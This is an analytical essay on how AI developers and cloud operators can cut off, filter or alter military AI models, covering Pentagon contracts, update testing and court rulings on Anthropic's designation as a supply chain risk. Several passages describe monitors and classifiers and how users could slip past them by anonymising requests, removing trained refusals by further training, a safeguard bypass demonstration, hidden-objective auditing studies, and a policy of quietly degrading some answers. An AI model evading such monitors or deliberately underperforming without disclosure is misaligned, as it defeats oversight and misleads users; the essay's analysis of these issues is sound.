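In these cases, a running service failed within hours. Intelligence lost its value within days, and threat data would probably have gone out of date over weeks or months. The effects of losing skilled people began to show after a month or two, and an air force that received few new parts lasted for years. There are only one or two cases of each kind, so the order is more reliable than the exact times.

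How quickly a system degrades without support may depend more on how much it relies on continuing outside inputs than on how advanced it is. According to TWZ, more advanced systems generally degrade faster, but Iran's F-14s, which were extremely advanced in 1979, do not fit this pattern well. The F-14 carried its own radar, computer and missiles and did not depend on a central logistics network. A Molniya with a Starlink terminal is far simpler, but it loses most of its range without the satellite link. The F-35 lies between the two. It has flown for six days without its unclassified squadron server, though its threat data would still become outdated.

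A force that loses a capability quickly may also recover it quickly. The Russians had substitute satellite terminals within a week, while Iran never brought its F-14 fleet back to full strength. A supplier that wants to stop an imminent operation gains most from being able to cut off a service the force is using. One that wants to weaken a rival for a generation can do more by withholding parts and training, but the rival can still fight in the meantime.

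### Hosted models and frozen models

An AI model that runs on its developer's computers, like Starlink, stops working for a client as soon as the supplier cuts off access, because the client can't store answers to questions it hasn't asked yet. The harm depends on what the client can fall back on. Office staff who used the model to draft memos can write them themselves, but a headquarters that used it to sort thousands of sensor reports an hour may no longer have enough analysts to take over.

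A client with its own copy of the weights is closer to Iran's position. Its model gets no more updates, and newer models will surpass it. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into a single scale, its capabilities index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. If that trend continues and a developer ends all support just after a client installs the best available model, the client's model will be about 7 points behind the best after six months and 28 points behind after two years.

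For an armed force, the opponent's model matters more than the best one in the world. Suppose the opponent's models are always a year behind the best and improve by 14 points a year. The opponent is 14 points behind the client when support ends, draws level after one year and is 14 points ahead after two. The length of the client's lead in years is the initial gap divided by the opponent's yearly gain. If the client's model were already six months old when support ended, its lead would be 7 points and last six months.

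This calculation gives the time until the client loses its advantage, which may be quite different from the model's endurance. Suppose the frozen model correctly translates 97 of every 100 pages of a foreign maintenance manual. Two years later it will still translate 97 correctly, even if a newer model manages 99 and the opponent has a better translator too. A gap of 28 points in general capability may hardly matter for a fixed task that the model already does well enough.

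The gap between the client's frozen model and newer ones matters much more when the opponent's progress makes the task harder. An opponent with a newer model can find and fix the flaws in its own software that the client's model was searching for, or write attacks that the older model doesn't recognise. A trick that fools the frozen model also keeps working until the client notices it and adds another defence.

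| Task | What changes after support ends | Likely endurance of a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating maintenance manuals | Very little | Years |
| Answering questions about current forces | The facts | Short, unless the client supplies new documents |
| Recognising vehicles in images | The opponent's vehicles and camouflage | Months or years, depending on the opponent |
| Attacking or defending computer networks | The software and the opponent's AI | Possibly only months |

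A client that has the model's weights can slow this ageing in a way that most F-35 buyers can't, by giving the model recent documents along with each question or training it further on new images. Ukraine could not simply update its jamming pods itself, because it relied on an American squadron to reprogram them. But training a model further requires engineers, suitable data and computing power. If the developer's staff did this work before the cut-off, the client may, like the Afghan Air Force, have too few people who can maintain its equipment.

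The computers also have to last. Chips and power supplies fail, and a client under embargo may be unable to buy new ones. It could keep spares or take parts from other machines, as Iran did with its aircraft. As machines failed, it could also run the model for fewer users, which would reduce the number of answers without changing them.

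## Where the model runs and who can stop it

Many military AI models run neither on the developer's servers nor on machines that the client owns. They run in a cloud, on computers that belong to another company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and that company may be able to stop a model that its developer can no longer reach. Whatever the contracts allow, the technical means to interfere depend on where the model runs:

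| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who can slow it | Who can see its use | Who can filter its outputs | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| A commercial cloud's government region | Cloud operator, and the developer if it runs the service | Cloud operator, and the developer if it runs the service | Client and whoever runs the service | Whoever runs the service | Whoever runs the service |
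| An air-gapped classified cloud | Client and cloud operator | Client and cloud operator | Client, and any cleared staff it lets in | Depends on the contract | Client, once a developer delivers a new model |
| Hardware the client owns | Client | Client | Client | Client | Client |
| A computer on the vehicle or weapon | Client, while it has a link or can reach the machine | Client, while it has a link or can reach the machine | Client, from a live link or from recordings | Client, before the mission | Client, between missions |

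In all five cases, the developer keeps one form of influence through how it trained the model. If it trained the model to refuse certain requests, those refusals are built into the weights, so every copy has them. A client that holds the weights can try to remove the refusals with further training, but it needs the skill to avoid damaging the model, and its licence may forbid doing so.

### The developer's own servers

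A supplier can withdraw a hosted model within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. SpaceX had a similar problem with Starlink, where it could limit all users more quickly than it could impose a limit that exempted Ukraine.

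The effect depended on how people used the model. According to 9to5Mac, new sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to another Claude model, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in an error. Programs that called Fable 5 directly also got errors. A person could therefore continue in a new session with a somewhat weaker model, but an automated system stopped until an engineer changed it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access on 30 June, after the government relaxed the controls.

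A foreign armed force that used a hosted American model would be a direct target of such an order. It might have a legal argument, because the weights never leave the developer's servers and Rozenshtein considers it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. But Anthropic obeyed the order long before a court could settle the question, and a force in mid-operation would have lost the model that same evening.

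The developer can also take less drastic steps on its own servers, such as giving other customers priority when computing power is short, which would slow the client's service. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

### A commercial cloud's government region

Large cloud companies set aside data centres for government work, with tighter security than their ordinary ones. The developer supplies the model, and the cloud operator runs the machines. In June 2025 the US government authorised Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work in clouds of this kind, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

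The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is probably another example. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced it on 9 February, but security testing took months, and it went live only on 31 August (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

In this arrangement the client depends on both the developer and the cloud operator. The cloud operator can close an account or run short of capacity even if the developer wants to continue the service. Microsoft, for example, has withdrawn services from an Israeli military unit. A contract with the developer is also of limited use until the model is available on a suitable cloud. When OpenAI agreed its classified deal with the Pentagon in February, its models weren't yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

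The two companies may also have interests in each other. The June order against Anthropic followed a demonstration of how to get past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, attributed the demonstration to a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. Rozenshtein writes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides it with computing power. If so, a cloud operator contributed to the loss of a model without switching anything off itself.

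### Claude Gov on classified networks

According to Amodei, Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. These networks are not connected to the public internet, so a cloud that serves them needs dedicated machines and staff with security clearances.

The developer can do very little once it has handed over its model. According to the district court's August order, Anthropic's role in deploying Claude Gov ends when it delivers the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block a prompt or affect an answer. If a user asked Claude Gov to help with mass surveillance of Americans, which Anthropic had banned, the monitor might record a high score, but Anthropic wouldn't know about it.

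The model also doesn't change after delivery. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, because changing its behaviour means training a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. Anthropic answers their questions but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

Much of this account comes from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in making his company look harmless. The government had an equally strong interest in contradicting him but offered no evidence against his statement. On 17 March Emil Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates, and the court noted the change.

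Anthropic could therefore influence the Pentagon's use of Claude through how it trained the model, what the contract allowed, and whether it supplied the next version. A refusal trained into the model might block a particular request, but otherwise none of these could stop an operation already under way.

### OpenAI's cloud-only terms

OpenAI describes a very different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it will deploy them only through the cloud, not on edge devices (computers on vehicles, weapons or other equipment in the field). It also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical safeguards around the model, and won't supply models without safety training.

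That stack includes classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a large one and might be able to block it. OpenAI runs and updates them to check for itself whether the Pentagon is respecting the company's limits. Its engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

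OpenAI accepted looser wording than Anthropic but kept more technical control. Anthropic's contract prohibited two uses that the company could neither detect nor prevent, while OpenAI's permits any lawful use within limits that OpenAI's own software helps to enforce. Michael had justified the action against Anthropic partly by the danger that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. Yet the Pentagon agreed to terms that, as OpenAI describes them, give OpenAI more means of doing this than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

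It isn't clear how much misuse the safety stack can prevent. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was writing about a rival that had just signed with the client he was losing. Classifiers do have a basic weakness in that they can examine a request and its answer but may be unable to infer the user's purpose. If the user replaces names with numbers, a request to find patterns in the movements of 500 people looks much the same whether they are foreign soldiers or American protesters.

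OpenAI also doesn't explain how it would update its classifiers on a network with no internet connection. Its cleared staff could presumably bring in new versions, or the cloud operator could install them. Either way, OpenAI would need the Pentagon's cooperation, which it doesn't need on its own servers. Even if the contract gives OpenAI full discretion over the safety stack, the company may therefore have somewhat less in practice.

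Google accepted much less control for the same kind of work. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google adjusts its safety settings at the government's request. The contract says the Pentagon shouldn't use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, Tom's Hardware reported. An air gap may stop a developer from reaching its model from outside, but each company still has to negotiate who sets the filters inside.

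### Changes to OpenAI's terms since February

OpenAI announced additions to the agreement on 2 March. The new text bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. This addresses much of Amodei's complaint that agencies can already buy such records legally. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

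The additions still leave gaps. The new text covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so the Pentagon may still be allowed to use information about Americans that it gathers while looking for something else. The clause on autonomous weapons, which OpenAI didn't change, applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force when the two sides signed it. But the published text gives a date for only one Pentagon policy, a January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. It also names several surveillance laws, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but doesn't specify whether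 later changes to them would count, so the two sides could easily disagree about what the text means.

Later changes are harder to trace. On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, would deploy AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", but gave no contract terms. Two months later Warren was still asking the Pentagon whether OpenAI's terms were the same as in February.

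Through a lawsuit, the American news site The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all provide for a two-way exchange of information. So a developer that can't see the Pentagon's prompts may still learn something about how the Pentagon uses its model, if the Pentagon chooses to tell it.

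In one of the documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. But *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had requested only final documents and that none of those it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. The clause is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but it doesn't establish that the signed contract required one. It also doesn't show that OpenAI loosened its terms after the February announcement, since the two sides seem to have agreed a version of this document on 6 February.

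### What a client still needs once it holds the weights

A client that has the weights and owns the computers can decide when the model runs and who may use it. If it rents the computers instead, the cloud operator can switch them off. Even a client with its own computers depends on others for some things.

The model may need a licence, which can be either a legal permission or a technical lock. If the developer withdraws the legal permission, it has to go to court to enforce this while the model keeps running, and a state at war may ignore the court. A technical lock is more dangerous to the client. If the program that runs the model must contact its maker's server every 30 days, the maker can stop the model within a month by not answering. An air-gapped machine can't contact the server, so the client would have to install a licence file, and should check before signing the contract whether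 that file will expire.

The client also needs chips, and few companies can design or make the ones that run large models well. The US government can restrict sales of them quickly. Rozenshtein notes that Washington had already blocked sales of advanced chips to China by sending letters that impose a licence requirement at once, and the June order against Anthropic probably took the same form. A country with a perfect copy of the weights could still lack the chips to run the model for more users.

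The operating system and the programs that run the model need security patches, though the weights don't. An air gap keeps most attackers out, but it also means someone has to carry the patches in. If the patches stop coming, the client has to be more careful about what it connects to the machine.

### Why developers rarely hand over weights

The weights of a very large model can cost a fortune to train, yet they fit on a portable drive. Once a copy leaves the developer's control, the developer can't get it back. A thief gets the trained model without paying for the training, and a rival or hostile state could run it for years.

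A developer that hands over a model's weights also gives up most safeguards. It can no longer see misuse, block it or withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous, and someone with the weights can train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer also has a commercial reason to host the model itself, because it earns money from each use and can raise the price later. The features that protect its property therefore also give it leverage over clients.

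Export law also complicates matters for foreign clients. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the US export-control list, and Trump removed them when he returned to office. A developer that delivers weights abroad today could need a licence for the next version.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which may benefit them more than charging fees would. But a client that wants the strongest models can't count on those being published.

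The classified cloud is a compromise between these interests. The weights leave the developer's servers but stay in a guarded facility with a limited number of cleared people. The Pentagon could get such terms because it is a large client and part of the developers' own government. A smaller foreign force would probably find such terms harder to get, and the developer might offer it only hosted access.

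### How much memory a model needs

A client with the weights may still be unable to put the model where it wants. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights, and the computer has to keep them in fast memory while the model runs. The memory they take up is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one:

- 1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes
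- 8 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 4 gigabytes

Developers can save memory by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, the larger model would still need 500 gigabytes. Each user's text also takes up memory while the model processes it.

Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight have 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the trillion-parameter model with 128 to spare. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so eight can use 5.6 kilowatts, not counting cooling. At that rate, a 100-watt-hour battery, about the capacity of a large laptop's, would run them for roughly a minute.

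The 4-gigabyte model fits on a small computer that draws a few tens of watts, which many drones can supply. It would also be fast enough for some tasks. An ordinary language model has to read all its parameters from memory to produce each piece of a word, so a computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second could produce at most 100 ÷ 4, or 25, pieces a second.

The strongest models stay in data centres, while small ones can run on board drones, because a vehicle can carry only so much weight and supply only so much power and cooling. Larger vehicles are less limited. A warship has generators and room for a rack of servers, so it could run a model whose hardware no small drone could lift.

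A drone often doesn't need a language model. A model that only recognises vehicles in images can have fewer than 100 million parameters, which take up less than 0.1 gigabytes at one byte each. Many companies and armed forces can train one themselves, so developers of the largest models have little power over this kind of weapon, whatever terms they set for their own products.

### When the link is lost

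A drone that relies on a model in a data centre loses it if the supplier cuts off access or the enemy jams the link. Depending on its design, the drone may then fly home, circle until the link returns, follow its last order or switch to a smaller model on board. Wei and Shu argue that a military system must specify such fallbacks in advance. They accept that shutting down whenever the model is unavailable may be safer than carrying on unchecked, but consider it brittle if the client has no other way to do the task.

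OpenAI relies on this dependence as a safeguard. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, so its models can't power them under a cloud-only contract. This is right about a weapon that has to keep choosing targets after it loses its link, but less convincing about one that stays connected. Russian operators used Starlink to steer drones by live video up to 100 kilometres away, and a model in a data centre could in principle take the operator's place. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the wording of the contract.

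In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for swarms of autonomous drones that respond to voice commands, Tom's Hardware reported.

A model on board a drone keeps working through jamming, but neither its developer nor the client can switch it off in flight. A commander who learns that civilians have entered the area, or that a ceasefire has begun, can't send the drone new instructions. The commander therefore has to set its limits before launch, such as an area it may not leave and a time after which it must stop looking for targets.

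## Whether a client can check a model update before relying on it

A client that stores a model's weights itself, or in a secure cloud, can stop the developer from changing the model while it is in use, but will eventually want a newer version. That version comes from the same developer as a finished file, and the client has to decide whether to let it take over the old version's work. The right to refuse an update protects the client only if it can tell a bad update from a good one and can manage with the old version in the meantime.

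### How retraining differs from a patch

A patch to ordinary software changes particular lines of code, so anyone with the source code can list the changed lines and work out which functions they could affect. Patches still go wrong, as when a new version of the F-35's software broke functions that had worked before. But an engineer with the source code can usually trace such a fault to the lines that cause it and repair them.

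Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, at once, and many of them contribute to more than one ability. A developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones, but nobody can tell from the resulting numbers that the model now translates Farsi less well. A model trained to refuse requests for help with making bombs may also refuse an army engineer who asks how to clear mines, because the two requests are similar. Or it may get worse at something that seems unrelated, such as summarising radio messages, and the developer may never find out why.

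The developer can describe in release notes what it meant to change in an update and what it measured afterwards, but those measurements probably didn't cover the client's own tasks.

Emil Michael's memorandum against Anthropic warned of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The undisputed evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California was that a deployed model cannot degrade or change on its own. This is true of the model's weights, but its answers can still change if the client gives it new documents, instructions or filters. The client therefore has to test the whole system and retest it after changing any part.

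### Accepting a new version

When the Pentagon tests a new Claude model, it sends prompts that imitate real uses, then compares the model's answers with a baseline and with people's answers. A thorough client would first pin its current version, along with the instructions and filters around it. If the client holds the model's files, it can record a digital fingerprint of each new file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and use it to check that the file it installs is the one it tested.

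The client needs its own test tasks. Last year's real requests are a good source, with answers that the client's experts have checked. The client should add cases that rarely occur in peacetime, such as hundreds of casualty reports arriving at once. It should also keep some of the tasks secret from the developer, who may otherwise train the model on them, even by accident. The model would then do better on the test than in real use.

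The client next runs both versions on the same tasks. A lower failure total can hide new failures. If the old version fails 500 of 10,000 tasks and the new one fails 400, the new version may have fixed 300 of the old failures and added 200 new ones, on tasks where staff have learned to trust the answers. If most of the 200 are in one language, the unit that works in that language should probably keep the old version.

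Refusals need a separate count from bad answers because they do a different kind of harm. A user notices a refusal at once but may act on a bad answer. Small samples can mislead here too. If the old version refuses 10 of 1,000 requests and the new one refuses 15, the difference could easily be due to chance, but chance is a poor explanation if the same rates appear in a sample of 10,000, with 100 refusals from the old version and 150 from the new one.

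After testing, the client can release the update in stages. First, the new version answers real requests without anyone acting on its answers. The client then gives it to a small share of users, in work where a mistake does little harm. At a million requests a day, a 1% release covers 10,000 requests, so a fault that affects 3 in 10,000 would probably occur on the first day, but somebody would have to notice it. Staff would notice a refusal but could easily miss that a fluent summary had left out one report.

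The client also needs to be able to return to the previous version. Storing the old weights costs very little, but keeping them ready to run is expensive. If each version needs eight H200 chips, keeping both loaded takes sixteen. A client with only eight has to unload one version before it can run the other. If its staff have rewritten their own programs to suit the new version, those programs may no longer work with the old one.

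A client can test an update to a hosted model but otherwise depends on the developer, which can retire the old version before the client finishes testing.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the new version passes 10,000 tests without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

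- (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05
- p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%

A model that failed more than 3 in 10,000 requests would have failed at least one test in 95 or more out of 100 such trials. At a million requests a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, and the true number could be far lower, or zero.

The same shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of clean tests, works for any large number of tests. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a day, the client would need about 3 million clean tests. A single failure in 10,000 tests raises the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000, or 470 a day.

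Somebody also has to mark the answers. At a minute each, 10,000 answers would take one person about a month of full-time work, and three million would take nearly 300 people a month. A computer can mark a translation of a part number, but an intelligence assessment often has no single correct answer to compare it with. The client could ask another model to mark the assessments, but would then have to find out how often that model is wrong.

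Whether 300 failures a day matter depends on the model's task. In office work, they would be hard to notice among the mistakes people already make. If the model sorts incoming missile warnings, even one could be unacceptable, and no sensible commander would rely on the model alone.

The calculation also understates the possible failure rate, because tests are seldom independent. A client may produce its 10,000 tests by wording each of 100 tasks in 100 ways. If the model tends to get every wording of a task right or every wording wrong, those tests are worth only about 100 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. Failures in use also cluster, since a thousand analysts who ask about the same new missile may all get the same wrong answer.

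### Behaviour that random tests miss

Testing can miss behaviour that appears only under a rare condition. If one request in 10 million meets the condition, 10,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of including it, but at a million requests a day it would occur about once every ten days. A condition that depends on war, such as reports of fighting around a certain city, might not occur until the client needed the model most.

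Good testers add targeted tests to random sampling. They change the names, dates and nationalities in a request to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't, and they concentrate on subjects where the developer has a reason to interfere. These tests find only the conditions that somebody thought to try.

Anthropic gave clients a reason to check model updates when it released its Fable 5 model in June 2026. According to a notice quoted by Willison (2026), safeguards would make the model less effective at helping with some requests connected with AI development. The model would neither refuse these requests nor hand them to another model, so users would get answers without knowing that they were worse than usual. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

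Even 10,000 clean tests would not rule out a rate of 0.03%. But the average rate matters less than how concentrated the affected requests were. If those organisations sent a typical amount of traffic, roughly 30% or more of their requests would have been affected, while almost everyone else could have tested for weeks and found nothing.

A day after the release, Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic had walked back the policy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the company was responding to criticism for quietly downgrading requests. The policy applied to a public product, not to the Pentagon's version of Claude, and users could object because Anthropic had announced it. Even so, the policy makes a client's fear of quiet restrictions harder to dismiss, because a leading developer had judged such restrictions acceptable for a purpose it cared about.

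Finding a behaviour that the developer hasn't announced is harder, and success seems to depend heavily on what the tester can see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams investigate a model with a deliberately hidden objective. The three teams that could study the weights and training data all found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. Lamerton and Roger's auditors, who also had only the models' answers, did no better at finding secret loyalties.

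These are small exercises with models that researchers had altered on purpose, so they don't show how likely a client is to receive such a model. But they are relevant to the Pentagon's tests, which, according to the court, consist of prompts. Prompts are a good way to find out how a model usually behaves but a much weaker way to find something its maker has hidden. A client that holds the weights could also examine them, if its licence allows this and it has people who know how, but a client of a hosted model can't.

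### The developer's own checks

Normally, only the developer has everything the successful teams had. It keeps the training data, the weights of every earlier version and a record of how each was made. A client's tests for hidden behaviour therefore largely supplement the developer's, and the client needs to know how good the developer's tests are.

Developers themselves now find it harder to check a model update. AI writes most of the code at the leading developers, including code that builds and tests new models, and engineers may review that code less carefully than they would have written it by hand. If an error in it changes what the next model learns, the company can honestly assure its clients that its staff inserted nothing, but that assurance covers only what the staff intended and what the company's checks caught.

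A client can ask for more than the developer's assurance. It could require a record of who or what changed the training code and who reviewed the change, and have independent auditors inspect it. It could also ask how the developer monitors its own AI systems while they work, and what that monitoring has found. Developers will resist some of these requests to protect trade secrets. A large client has the best chance of getting them accepted before it signs a contract, while other companies are still bidding.

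### The cost of refusing an update

A client that doubts an update can stay on the old version for a few weeks with very little disadvantage. If it waits much longer, its model becomes outdated, just as it would if the developer had ended support.

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon, best known for its "any lawful use" clause, also aims to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. It makes a developer's ability to support that pace a main criterion for buying models. One person can mark 10,000 answers in 30 days, but that leaves little time to release an update in stages, or to send a faulty version back to the developer and test its replacement.

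In practice the Pentagon has been slower. ChatGPT launched on GenAI.mil more than six months after its announcement, though it was new to the platform and later versions may pass more quickly. Still, if a deadline forces testers to justify every day of delay, they will probably accept a new version despite a few unexplained refusals that they would otherwise have investigated.

A client can reduce the pressure by deciding task by task when to update. It could keep translating maintenance manuals with a two-year-old model, while its network defenders adopt each new version after a short test. Running several versions at once takes more machines and staff, but it prevents the developer from using a single update to change everything the client does.

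### From the kill switch to the next version

Two American courts have considered how much power new versions give a developer, in the cases Anthropic brought in California and Washington over its designation as a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon feared a wartime shutdown. In response, Anthropic relied on sworn statements by Thiyagu Ramasamy and its chief science officer that the company can't reach a model after delivery. In the Washington case, it also denied having any "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The government's lawyers eventually wrote in the California case that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

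On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the company "undisputedly lacks" access to models in use. She also rejected the new argument about updates, because the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it. A possible danger in a future model therefore did not justify acting in March without first hearing Anthropic's side. The Pentagon had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it didn't claim to have found any.

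Lin also noted that the government had offered nothing to suggest that its own tests would miss a vulnerability. That finding concerns the evidence in the case and doesn't establish that prompts would expose a behaviour a developer had carefully hidden. The experiments with hidden objectives suggest that they might not. The government could have made that argument in detail, but doing so would have meant admitting a weakness in how it tests every other company's models.

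Lin's comparison with other suppliers is harder to rebut. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin noted that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. Replacing Anthropic would therefore reduce the danger only if the next developer was more trustworthy. The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic mainly because the company had questioned one use of Claude and criticised the Pentagon in public. She considered this far too little to suggest sabotage.

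### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one (192 F.4th 537). Judges' remarks at the May hearing had suggested this outcome. Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still be concerned that "the model is unpredictable" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

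Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports how Katsas, in a majority opinion joined by Rao, replied to Anthropic's denial that it has a kill switch. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, a developer can influence a client's system through the next version without having access to the one in use.

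The two courts hardly disagree about the technology. Lin stressed that the Pentagon chooses when to install a new model, while Katsas stressed that it will have to install one eventually. Katsas is closer to the truth for a force that wants to keep up with its rivals, because choosing the date is worth less when every month of waiting puts it at a disadvantage. This is a form of the hold-up problem. But "cannot" is too strong for the many tasks that an old model would still do well.

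The appeals court majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the Pentagon considers necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It also took up Hegseth's warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

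Testing can detect a new version trained to refuse certain lawful requests much more easily than it can rule out an unexpected refusal in the middle of an operation. If Anthropic trained a version to refuse even a tenth of one kind of lawful request, a test with 50 such prompts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one refusal, and the Pentagon could reject the version. Unexpected refusals can happen with any developer's model, including one whose maker has signed an "any lawful use" clause. The majority's argument is therefore good evidence that a developer keeps influence through new versions, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to fail.

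The judges also had to consider whether the Pentagon could have taken a milder step. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that doesn't trust a model can simply stop doing business with the company. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly. The majority accepted a "clean break" because the alternative was a slow and expensive inquiry into every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. The opinion is persuasive about how much work that inquiry would take. A contractor may have built Claude into a product that the Pentagon never tested as an AI model, and that product would stay in place if the Pentagon ended only its own contract with Anthropic.

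### Two laws and a dissent

The courts could reach opposite results partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. The California case concerned section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks. The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under that law.

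| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Similar acts, and also "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Whether openly stated limits can count | No, according to Lin | Yes, according to the majority; no, according to the dissent |
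| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion |

Much of the second case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. The 2018 Act lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

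Henderson's distinction between open restrictions and deceptive changes matches what a client can check. An open restriction gives the Pentagon something to test for and a reason to buy elsewhere, while tests are likely to miss a deceptive change. If the law treats both alike, a developer gains little legally by being open about its limits. Advance warning that a model will refuse certain orders helps whoever chooses the model for an operation, although, as the majority could answer, it doesn't help a commander during the operation when the model refuses.

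The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the company lost its place because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI.

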